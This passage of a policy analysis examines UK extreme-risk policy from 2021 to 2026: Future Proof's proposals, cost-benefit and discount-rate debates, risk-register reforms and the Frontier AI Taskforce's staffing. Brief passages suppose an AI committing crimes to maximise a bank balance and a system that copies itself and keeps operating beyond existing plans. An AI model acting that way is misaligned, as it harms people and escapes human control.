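The authors also wanted more money for four kinds of technical safety research:

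- Alignment: training systems to pursue what people actually want. In the working paper, Ord gives the example of a system told to maximise the money in a bank account, which might commit crimes to do it.
- Robustness: making systems behave well in unfamiliar situations or when someone tries to manipulate them.
- Interpretability: finding out how a model works inside and why it might fail.
- Assurance: getting enough evidence of reliability to use a system where mistakes could be disastrous.

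Belfield and Stokes (2021), in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, argued for research on extreme risks on the day of the report's launch. They stressed that it would help Britain compete as well as keep people safe, and cited Ord's comparison that the world spends about $100 million a year on existential risk, less than it spends on ice cream.

The AI proposals that the longtermist organisations put to the government in 2021 were mostly about expertise, research and defence. *Future Proof* asked for legal duties on companies that make DNA, but not on AI companies. It also did not propose licences for AI developers, safety tests before a model's release or an international summit on AI.

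### What the proposals would have to achieve to pay for themselves

The authors argue that preparing for disasters costs far less than suffering them, but do not calculate how effective their proposals would have to be. A simple version needs only the annual cost and the £300 billion that they give as the cost of Covid-19 in 2020:

£53.4 million ÷ £300 billion = 0.000178, or about 1 in 5,600

The package's expected saving would equal its cost if it lowered the annual chance of a loss that large by 1 in 5,600. If that chance were 1% a year, the proposals would have to reduce it to about 0.982%. The total probably counts £4.1 million twice, and removing the duplicate lowers the required reduction to about 1 in 6,100.

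Britain can do little to stop a pandemic from starting abroad, so much of the package's benefit would have to come from limiting the damage. If such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the package would also pay for itself by cutting the disaster's cost by £5.3 billion, or less than 2%.

That is a low bar, but the calculation has gaps. The £300 billion is the rise in forecast government borrowing for 2020/21 between March and November 2020, from £55 billion to £394 billion, rounded down. It leaves out deaths, illness, lost schooling and later costs. It also includes support payments, which moved money from the state to households and firms and were not a loss to the country as a whole. A fuller estimate would probably be higher, which would make the test easier to pass. However, nine proposals have no cost estimate, and some of these, such as new research programmes, could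 be expensive. Screening DNA orders would also cost companies money.

The combined figure covers proposals with very different break-even points. Leaving aside the one-off prize, the biosecurity measures cost £2 million a year and need to prevent a loss on Covid's scale only once in 150,000 years on average. This is easy to believe, because pandemics do happen. Unless it paid for itself through better medicine or cleaner energy, the computing pool would need to lower the annual chance of an equally costly AI disaster by about 1 in 8,600. There was no past AI disaster from which to estimate that chance, and nobody could show in 2021 how much a given amount of computing power would reduce it. The break-even calculation is therefore a strong argument for the biosecurity proposals, but for the AI proposals it only shows how large a reduction in risk a minister would have to assume.

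### Does the case depend on longtermism?

*Future Proof* argues mainly from the cost of Covid, but Ord's working paper also appeals to future generations, describing the stakes of existential catastrophes as uniquely high because they would harm "both present citizens and potential future ones". If the recommendations made sense only to people who accepted that reasoning, *Future Proof* would have been presenting a contested philosophy as prudent budgeting.

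Counting future people can enormously change estimates of a catastrophe's harm. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives an example in which ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a century and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. The Earth's destruction today would then take about 10<sup>17</sup> lives, ten million times the number of people alive now. The paper suggests that policy should follow the majority's view of future lives, which may not give them that much weight.

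In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments don't need this reasoning. They think a state that gave overwhelming weight to the existence of future generations would cut pensions, medical care and the arts for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and that voters would reject those cuts. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values a small reduction in people's risk of death by what those people would pay for it.

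Shulman and Thornley use the United States as their example. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people and, mostly using Ord's estimates, put the risk of one from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. They estimate that a set of preventive measures would cost up to $400 billion over the decade and lower that decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US transport department's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. They also estimate that four-fifths of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

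The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They find this plausible, but they don't derive it from evidence about any particular measure. The reduction also depends on how large the risk is. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament among biologists and people with strong forecasting records to estimate how much dangerous advances in biology could raise annual mortality. The estimates run from 0.002% to 0.04%, a twentyfold range. If Shulman and Thornley's total were twenty times too high, the risk over the decade would be about 0.09%, and no policy could reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

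There is a good argument for spending on pandemic prevention that doesn't depend on forecasts of human extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this would mean cutting the existing risk by about a fifth. The argument is based on the record of past pandemics and strongly supports *Future Proof*'s biosecurity chapter, but there is no equivalent for AI.

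Shulman and Thornley are not independent reviewers either. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and they thank Ord and Hilton for comments. Anyone can check their arithmetic, but the estimates they use come largely from the same circle that produced *Future Proof*.

A longtermist could also deny that longtermism leads to such extreme sacrifices. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens. Similarly, few people who value foreigners' lives equally want to give away most of the national budget. But this leaves officials without a rule for how much to spend, which they would have if they used cost-benefit analysis.

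*Future Proof* fits Shulman and Thornley's approach. Their clearest example of spending that mainly helps later generations is a refuge in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. They would fund refuges only as much as citizens were willing to pay for, and reckon that $5 a year from each American would be enough for extensive ones. *Future Proof* doesn't ask for refuges, and nearly everything it proposes would be worth considering for the sake of people alive in 2021, if those people thought the risks were real.

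Longtermism may have had more influence on which risks the report covered. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, because humanity would probably recover. Shulman and Thornley point out that preventing nuclear war is therefore a higher priority for a government trying to save lives soon than for one trying to protect the distant future. *Future Proof* includes some nuclear proposals but no general plan for avoiding nuclear war. Its stated reason, that officials already worked on nuclear security, is fair, but a longtermist ranking would have led to much the same choice.

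### The discount rate

One proposal gives people in the future a much bigger role. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether public projects are worth their cost, tells officials to discount later costs and benefits. A benefit that arrives in *t* years is worth its value then divided by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> today. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, set out the Treasury's formula for the annual rate, *r*:

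*r* = *δ* + *μg* + *L* = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

- *δ* is pure time preference, the lower weight that a benefit gets simply because it comes later.
- *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and *μ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Together they reflect the idea that £100 will matter less to our richer descendants.
- *L* is an allowance for risk, including the chance that a catastrophe wipes out the benefit.

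Ord and colleagues wanted the government to set *δ* to zero, lower the overall discount rate, and make it fall faster in the long run. The other parts of the formula concern wealth and risk, but *δ* gives people's welfare less weight because of when they live. Removing it follows from the view that future people matter as much as we do. Someone who cared only about people alive today would have little reason to remove it for projects that pay off in a hundred years.

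Still, this is a mild form of longtermism. Some economists also reject pure time preference on grounds of fairness, and the Green Book already asked officials to test very long projects with *δ* at zero. The remaining 3% rate would still shrink distant benefits quickly. HM Treasury also ignores everything more than 125 years ahead when it calculates a project's net present value. A committed longtermist would object far more to that limit than to the half a percentage point that *δ* adds to the discount rate, but *Future Proof* did not ask the Treasury to remove the limit.

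Future Proof also argued that the formula fails for major disasters, however much one values future people. This is partly because the formula assumes that people in the future will be richer. A disaster might leave them poorer, and each pound of protection would then be worth more to them.

Five years later, an independent review for the Treasury rejected the first argument and accepted something close to the second. Freeman and Groom recommended keeping *δ* at 0.5% and dropping the test at zero. But they proposed a new adjustment for rare economic disasters. They also proposed a rate of 1.5%, in exceptional cases, for projects that protect society when things go badly wrong, such as pandemic preparedness. Most other projects would start at 3%.

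This table compares the present value of a £1 million benefit under the different discount rates. All the rates fall over time, and the rate in the second row is always half a percentage point below the Treasury's.

| Discount rate | Benefit in 20 years | Benefit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's existing rates (3.5%, later 3% and 2.5%) | £503,000 | £51,000 |
| The same with *δ* at zero | £554,000 | £83,000 |
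| Freeman and Groom's rates for pandemic preparedness and similar projects | £742,000 | £339,000 |

The reviewers' rates would help pandemic preparedness far more than *Future Proof*'s zero rate, without giving future people any extra weight. The reviewers' recommendations are not Treasury policy. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which cites the Green Book of February 2026, still sets the standard rate at 3.5%.

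## What changed in UK risk registers and resilience policy, 2021 to 2026

The Treasury kept its discount rate in the five years after *Future Proof*, but the Cabinet Office now looks further ahead when it assesses accidents and natural hazards, publishes far more of the National Security Risk Assessment, asks outside experts to challenge it, and assesses chronic risks separately. The longtermist organisations had asked for much of this, but so had a House of Lords committee, a team of engineers and the Covid-19 Inquiry. It is therefore hard to tell whose advice led to the changes.

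### The Lords committee

The House of Lords set up its Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, chaired by Lord Arbuthnot, in October 2020. The committee heard 85 witnesses, received 99 written submissions and read the less classified of the two versions of the government's National Security Risk Assessment. It concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published on 3 December 2021, that the assessment was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it".

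The longtermist organisations had good access to this committee. Three of its twelve members, Lords Rees, Browne and Triesman, declared ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Triesman was a visiting researcher. Three of the 85 witnesses came from the Cambridge centre or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord, Hilton, the Cambridge centre and the Oxford institute's biosecurity researchers also sent written evidence.

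The committee drew on these witnesses on pandemics and unlikely disasters generally. Its warning that the technology for engineering a biological weapon was "rapidly progressing" came from Cassidy Nelson. Piers Millett recalled that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions, and argued that some rare events are too destructive to ignore. Simon Beard of the Cambridge centre was more cautious and warned against the "hype" around techniques for studying the future.

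The peers adopted the term "extreme risk" but broadened its meaning. In *Future Proof* it covers global threats. The committee's definition also includes national and regional events that damage many parts of society and stop the government from achieving its strategic aims, so a long power cut across Britain could count as extreme. Whittlestone and Hobson's *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* had also defined global catastrophic and existential risk, but the committee's definition has no separate category for either.

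The committee's boldest recommendation was to create an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any department and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit departments and publish its own analysis of how ready the country was. The former minister Oliver Letwin told the peers that a minister for resilience would not be enough, because no minister of that rank could make the chancellor and the prime minister spend money on "something that is not happening".

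The peers' proposal looks like Ord's three lines of defence with two of them merged. Ord wanted a Chief Risk Officer inside government and a separate institute outside it to check the officer's work. The peers gave both jobs to one body outside government. Ord's influence is plausible but hard to establish. The passage that argues for the office cites Letwin, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and several others, but not Ord. None of the remarks it quotes contains the title "Chief Risk Officer". The title could have come from Ord, who had proposed it, but it is also standard in banking and insurance. Letwin had endorsed *Future Proof*, so he was not entirely independent of Ord.

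On method, the committee asked the Cabinet Office to:

- assess risks over five years instead of two, and update the assessments every year;
- add a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks;
- plot impact against vulnerability as well as against likelihood;
- give several scenarios for a risk that could take different forms;
- publish the less secret version of the assessment, except where this would harm national security.

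Support for these changes went well beyond the longtermist organisations, and some officials wanted reform before *Future Proof* appeared. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Two of his predecessors joined him in asking for more scenarios. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the assessment at the Cabinet Office, defended the two-year period, saying officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short time. But he also said finding independent challenge was probably his highest priority for the next round.

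Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report in the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), but they did not set up the proposed office.

### The engineers' review and the Resilience Framework

The Cabinet Office had already commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method in 2021. Joan Cordiner, a professor of process engineering at Sheffield, led the work. Her team studied how the nuclear, chemical and other industries handle risk, and interviewed people responsible for major risks in companies and government.

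According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023), the engineers made twelve recommendations for immediate use, including a separate process for chronic risks. They also offered a more radical "blank page" alternative to the existing method. Their general principles included focusing on impact, tracing how one failure causes another and considering a range of scenarios. These principles overlap heavily with the Lords' recommendations and with Hilton's criticisms.

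The government's Resilience Framework followed in December 2022. It referred to the engineers' twelve recommendations, committed the government to an annual statement to Parliament on resilience and created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office. That post was the nearest the government came to a Chief Risk Officer, but its holder would be a civil servant who promoted standards and good practice, without the authority over ministers' plans that Ord had wanted.

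Officials completed the assessment behind the 2023 National Risk Register in autumn 2022, using 25,000 pieces of data, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, so the register's scored scenarios came from an assessment that was more or less complete before the public excitement about AI began.

### What the 2023 register added

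The new register appeared on 3 August 2023 with 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020. Most of the increase came from disclosure. As CLTR pointed out in its response, officials had previously kept many of the extra risks in the classified assessment. For the first time, the public version used the same structure and method as the classified one. Newly public entries included drones disrupting transport and damage to undersea cables. This gave the peers the openness they wanted, but not the shorter document. They had thought the classified assessment too long to be useful, and the former national security adviser Lord Ricketts had found even 38 risks a poor guide to where money should go.

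The longer horizon was a real but limited change of method. An accident with a steady 0.05% chance of happening each year has about a 0.1% chance over two years and 0.25% over five, which moves it from the lowest likelihood band on the 2023 scale to the next. But every other small, steady risk also becomes about two and a half times as likely, so the order of the risks stays the same. The longer horizon affects the ranking mainly when a danger is growing, which was Hilton's argument for adopting it.

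Malicious risks stayed at two years, and this creates a new distortion. Take an accident and an attack that each have a 2% chance of happening in any year:

- Accident, over five years: 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> = 9.6%, which scores 4 for likelihood
- Attack, over two years: 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup> = 4.0%, which scores 3

The matrix puts an attack one column to the left of an equally likely accident or natural hazard. This makes a deliberate release of an engineered pathogen, one of *Future Proof*'s main concerns, look less likely by comparison. The Cabinet Office treats the two kinds of risk differently because it thinks it can assess accidents and natural hazards with confidence further ahead. Readers who compare dots on the matrix still need to correct for the difference.

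The 2023 edition gave more information about national emergencies, a few of them catastrophic for Britain, but did not add extreme risks in *Future Proof*'s sense to the scored list. Its pandemic scenario would kill about 1.25% of the UK population. If the same share of people died worldwide, the toll would be around 100 million, an eighth of the "tenth of humanity" threshold in the research that *Future Proof* cites. Officials made the scenario less specific to flu, but the Centre thought it still covered too narrow a range. The register included conventional and nuclear attacks on the UK, but without public scores.

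The 2020 edition had short sections on what the government was doing about each risk. The Centre complained that the 2023 edition replaced them with the capabilities needed for response and recovery, which left out most work on prevention. Two years after *Future Proof*, the Centre was still asking for named owners, deadlines and a clear audit process, which were the main functions of its most ambitious proposal, the three lines of defence.

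### How AI was both recognised and removed

Press reports disagreed on whether the 2023 register included AI. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023), published in Civil Service World, reported that officials had "dropped" AI, climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance. The University of Sheffield described the same decision more neutrally, as separating out chronic risks on the engineers' advice. The US news site AlterNet, however, listed the rise of AI among the gravest threats in the register.

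Officials took chronic risks out of the National Security Risk Assessment, and the public register followed that change. The register's text named AI as a chronic risk, and the deputy prime minister's foreword mentioned its dangers. But the register still had no AI scenario, so ministers had publicly acknowledged the risk without giving emergency planners anything to plan for.

The Centre objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, citing accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation as examples. It did not mention loss of control or human extinction, and someone who worried only about present harms could have made the same complaint. It also welcomed the government's plan for a central team to monitor AI risks, announced in its AI white paper earlier that year.

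The government's choice is defensible where AI contributes to a kind of emergency the register already covered. If a criminal uses AI to attack a bank, for example, the emergency is still a cyberattack. The choice is harder to defend if AI produces an emergency that existing plans do not fit. A plan for restoring a bank's computers is designed for attacks by people whom the police can pursue, and it might be of little use against a system that copies itself and keeps operating. The classification is also based on how slowly AI develops, which is a poor guide to how fast an accident could unfold.

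### The 2025 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published the next register, *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), on 16 January 2025. It was the first edition to reflect officials' move from occasional large rounds of risk assessment to rolling reassessment. The peers had asked for annual updates, and several of their witnesses had wanted a "live" document.

The UK Government published its *Chronic risks analysis*, the first of its kind, on 8 July 2025, almost two years after removing chronic risks from the register. It identifies 26 risks under seven themes but has full entries for only 25, because officials were still reviewing their work on end-to-end encryption.

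For each risk, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* sets out current evidence, examples of vulnerabilities, measures already in place and possible futures. It does not use the register's method because the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science judged that estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are continuous and affect many systems. Officials also held workshops on how the risks might develop and mapped how one could worsen another. This approach avoids plotting guesses on a chart, but a minister cannot use the analysis to decide whether AI deserves more money than, say, plant pests, which have an entry of similar form.

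The AI entry focuses on frontier AI. It covers biased decisions, privacy, copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. It links AI to the design of biological weapons and warns that an arms race could make international agreement harder. It says progress may outpace safety measures but does not mention loss of control.

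That omission would be surprising if a longtermist network had been setting the agenda for resilience policy. Most of the entry would satisfy critics who think the government neglects present harms. The bioweapons link and the focus on frontier models reflect concerns in *Future Proof*, but by 2025 many people outside the longtermist network shared them.

### Loss of control and the 2026 register

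In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 25 February, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not say whether it would (Jarvis, 2026). He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it too. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

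Some officials were therefore taking the possibility seriously. But councils, hospitals, businesses and the emergency services plan from the national register, not the science department's. Jarvis did not describe the department's scenarios, their likelihood or the plans for responding to them, so local planners could not use his answer.

The government published the next edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It added seven risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) names five of them: interference in the democratic process; cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems; and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide CrowdStrike computer outage of July 2024. None of these five is a loss-of-control scenario. The announcement presents AI as making cyberattacks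 more frequent and sophisticated, which is close to what the Centre asked for in 2023.

A companion document from the same day, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), discusses AI among "longer term challenges" and mentions the economy, jobs, social trust, cyberattacks on supply chains and deepfakes. Officials had not moved AI as a whole into the acute category, though that category now included some emergencies with AI as a cause.

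Officials could add an AI loss-of-control scenario to the register without estimating its probability. The register had already included attacks on the UK without public scores, and in 2026 it gave wide ranges for another uncertain risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that officials put the likelihood of a digital outage between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact between moderate and catastrophic. An unscored AI scenario would at least require a department to decide who was in charge and what they would need. The best reason for leaving it out is that hospitals and councils may have to do little beyond what they would already do in a large cyberattack or power failure.

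Pandemics remained at the top of the assessment. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, the professional body for business continuity, identifies a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the most severe risks in the 2026 edition. The Cabinet Office had by then extended its pandemic planning from respiratory disease to all five routes of transmission. In July 2026 it reported £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres and about £1 billion for health protection measures under a new pandemic strategy. *Future Proof* had estimated the cost of its regular biosecurity measures at £2 million a year.

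### What became of Future Proof's proposals

Several outcomes lie outside the risk registers. The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 created a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring together government, industry and researchers. In October 2024 the science department published voluntary guidance for companies on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In November 2023 the government raised funding for its AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for researchers, to £300 million. In its AI strategy of June 2022, the Ministry of Defence promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI, but did not rule out AI in the systems that support a decision to launch.

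| Proposal | Outcome | Official document | Who else asked, or had done something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer | Not adopted; a less powerful Head of Resilience instead | Resilience Framework, 2022 | House of Lords |
| Independent extreme risks institute | Not adopted; expert panels with independent chairs instead | Resilience Action Plan report, 2026 | House of Lords and the Covid-19 Inquiry, for a general resilience body |
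| Longer horizon | Partly: five years for non-malicious risks, two for malicious ones | National Risk Register, 2023 | House of Lords; Vallance |
| Vulnerability assessment | Partly: new data on vulnerable people, and a pilot that assesses capabilities | Covid-19 Inquiry update, 2025 | House of Lords; Covid-19 Inquiry |
| Red team | Partly: a pilot planned for autumn 2025 | Covid-19 Inquiry update, 2025 | Spiegelhalter; Covid-19 Inquiry |
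| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Adopted | Biological Security Strategy, 2023 | Synthetic biology already had a similar council |
| DNA synthesis screening | Partly: voluntary guidance | Science department guidance, 2024 | The main industry consortium already screened orders |
| Pool of computing power | Adopted on a larger scale | AI Research Resource announcement, 2023 | The government's independent review of computing |
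| No AI in nuclear command | Partly: human control, but no ban on AI | Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | A US government commission made a similar proposal |

Officials and their critics use the word "vulnerability" differently. Ord and the Centre wanted to know how badly a disaster would damage the country, given its safeguards and plans. The government's new Risk Vulnerability Tool instead estimates how many people are especially likely to suffer in an emergency, for example because of their health or housing. A pilot that officials began with the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2025 is closer to what Ord and the Centre wanted. It compares the impact of a wide range of scenarios with the country's ability to respond. Kristen MacAskill, an engineering lecturer at Cambridge, had suggested much the same to the peers.

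Ministers generally accepted the proposals in the table that gave officials more information, expertise or equipment, but resisted those that would have given an outsider power over departments or committed the armed forces to a strict prohibition. They would probably have responded the same way whoever had made the proposals, since few governments willingly accept an independent auditor.

### Who deserves the credit?

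The Cabinet Office credits the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Lords inquiry for the 2023 changes. It credits the Covid-19 Inquiry, which published its first report in July 2024, for later reforms. The UK Government (2025) listed expert panels, red teams, stronger Cabinet Office leadership and the new work on vulnerability as responses to that inquiry's recommendations. Neither account mentions the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

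The sources a department credits are an imperfect guide to who influenced it. A department has much more reason to cite a royal academy, a parliamentary committee or a judge-led inquiry than a think tank that commented on a draft. The Centre's method of offering officials "extra hands" would leave little public evidence even when it worked.

Everyone involved also has an interest in who gets credit for the changes. The Lords committee had asked for publication in 2021, after reading the document and finding much of the secrecy unwarranted. The University of Sheffield, whose professor led the engineers' review, therefore overstates the review's role when it writes that the government declassified more information "as a result of the review". In its response to the 2023 register, the Centre welcomed the longer horizon without claiming to have brought it about.

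To claim credit, the Centre or its funders would need more than a list of recommendations that later became policy. Almost every reform of the register had several sponsors, some with more authority than a new think tank. Vallance advised the prime minister, and the engineers had a contract with the team that wrote the assessment. Most importantly, Covid-19 had discredited the assessment. Hargreaves had told the peers that other governments regarded it as a gold standard, as Arbuthnot recalled when the House of Lords debated the committee's report in January 2023. After such a large failure, officials would probably have revised their method even if *Future Proof* had never appeared.

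The longtermist organisations more plausibly had an indirect role. Hilton and Rees had campaigned for the Lords committee, and the Cabinet Office names the committee's inquiry as an influence. If the committee would not have been appointed without their campaign, they deserve some of the credit that officials give to the Lords. But nine of the committee's members had declared no ties to the Cambridge centre, and most of the evidence came from elsewhere.

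The Biosecurity Leadership Council is the best candidate for direct influence. *Future Proof* recommended a leadership council on biosecurity, and the government created one two years later. But officials already had a similar body for synthetic biology as a model, and ministers had already promised to review the biological security strategy. The computing pool is a weaker case, because companies and universities wanted one for commercial and scientific reasons unrelated to extreme risks.

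Longtermist organisations can claim much less credit on AI. The Centre's 2023 complaint may have helped bring AI-driven cyberattacks into the discussion of acute risks, but by 2026 the attacks themselves were reason enough to discuss them. Loss of control, the danger most closely associated with longtermist thinking, was still in a separate departmental register. Any influence these organisations had on the government's approach to frontier AI did not come mainly through the officials who run the national risk assessment.

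## Who staffed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the conflict-of-interest charges

The Frontier AI Taskforce worked in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), separately from the Cabinet Office officials who run the national risk assessment. Many of its experts came from outside the civil service. Some had worked for AI companies, and some had taken grants from effective-altruist donors. Journalists argued that these ties explained why Britain was worrying about AI catastrophes. The Taskforce named enough of its people and partners for readers to check part of that charge by counting how many had such ties.

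### From adopting AI to testing it

Ministers announced the Taskforce in March 2023 and gave it £100 million on 24 April. It was to work on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its initial purpose was mainly economic. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers promised "sovereign" British capabilities, spending on infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first public service pilots within six months. The plan included safety from the start, largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

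The government modelled the Taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had been free to make decisions quickly. The chair would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Matt Clifford advised them on setting up the Taskforce until they found a chair. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies, and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research.

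On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, founder of the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, to lead its Foundation Model Taskforce. Earlier that year he had called for the world to "slow down the race to God-like AI", according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, still mentioned the opportunities of AI, but the key focus was now safety research before the Bletchley summit. AI companies had agreed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The Taskforce reported no public service pilots in either of its 2023 progress reports.

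A House of Lords committee (2024) traced the same shift, from balancing innovation against risk to focusing primarily on safety. Hogarth had given the peers his explanation on 12 September 2023, in a hearing published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He denied that he had dropped the opportunities and called the order of work "a sequencing challenge". He said that companies were "marking their own homework" on safety and that the state had almost nobody who could check it. He was most worried about AI that helped people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and noted that the WannaCry computer attack had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts.

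The Taskforce's new emphasis on safety was public by mid-June, but Hogarth did not announce his board and first researchers until September. Most of the people whom journalists investigated therefore joined after the Taskforce had turned towards safety, which makes it harder to argue that its staff changed its purpose. Two exceptions are Clifford, who had advised ministers from April, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused a PhD to join the department that month. Hogarth credited Rajkumar with having "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety.

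### How Hogarth and his officials filled the posts

The Taskforce advertised engineering jobs on LinkedIn, invited expressions of interest through an online form, borrowed staff from universities and partner organisations, and relied on word of mouth. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join" and an "emerging international network of people who take this technology seriously". Critics could have cited these words of Hogarth's as evidence that the Taskforce recruited through a network.

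He did not explain in either report how he had chosen the advisory board. The department had recently had a more formal advisory board at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that studied how public services used algorithms. Its eight experts came through the standard public appointments process, and a former member told The Record that the board had also kept minutes. The department disbanded that board in September 2023, without an announcement, while the Taskforce was growing. The department said that the members had served fixed terms and that it could now draw on a broader group of experts.

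In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that all appointments would comply with DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and that staff who left would be subject to the usual rules on jobs after government. DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official, was responsible for the Taskforce's spending.

### Counting the people

The two progress reports name thirteen people who ran, advised or led research for the Taskforce, not counting Rajkumar, who advised the technology secretary, or staff of partner organisations. The questions for each person are whether they had ties to effective altruism, to AI companies, and to national security.

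A strict definition counts only direct ties:

- Effective altruism: the person received a grant from an effective-altruist funder, or worked for or advised one.
- AI companies: the person worked for or held shares in a developer of frontier AI.

A loose definition also counts money given to the person's organisation, board seats at organisations such donors supported, work at other technology companies, and friendly contact with the people behind *Future Proof*. In the table, an asterisk marks a tie that counts only under the loose definition. A dash means that neither official documents nor the 2023 press investigations recorded a tie.

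| Person | Role | Effective altruism | AI companies | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | – | Shares in Anthropic and other AI companies | – |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | – | – | – |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board | Podcast with three people behind *Future Proof*\* | DeepMind's founders invested in his firm\* | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Board | Open Philanthropy grant to his institute\* | Google grants to his institute\* | – |
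| Paul Christiano | Board | Advised Open Philanthropy | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 | – |
| Matt Collins | Board | – | – | Deputy national security adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Board | – | – | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Alex van Someren | Board | – | – | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Board | – | – | – |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | – | – | – |
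| David Krueger | Helped to plan the research | About $2.3 million in grants | – | – |
| Jade Leung | Joined in October | Had sat on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience\* | Came from OpenAI | – |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Worked on social harms | – | Led an AI ethics team at Twitter\* | – |

Stokes-Lampard was a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Ilott had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Krueger was an academic at Cambridge, and Gal was an academic at Oxford, where he kept his post.

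| Tie | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 2 of 13 (15%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| AI companies | 3 of 13 (23%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Either of these | 4 of 13 (31%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| National security | 3 of 13 (23%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| None | 6 of 13 (46%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

People with ties to effective altruism were a minority on either definition. A critic can reach a majority only by also counting ties to AI companies and accepting the weakest links. That standard would include Neil Lawrence, who is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge and used to work for Amazon. Lawrence chaired the disbanded board in its last months and was among the sharpest critics of Hogarth's priorities, so a definition that puts him in the same network as Christiano is too loose to be useful.

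The strict count, by contrast, is too low. It leaves out Leung's seat on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which was a real responsibility at an organisation funded largely with effective-altruist money. Including it would raise the strict figure to three of thirteen. The thirteen also include people who were unlikely to design tests of AI models, such as the director of GCHQ. Among the six AI specialists (Bengio, Christiano, Gal, Krueger, Leung and Chowdhury), two had strict ties to effective altruism and four had loose ones. The movement was therefore much better represented among the specialists than on the Taskforce as a whole.

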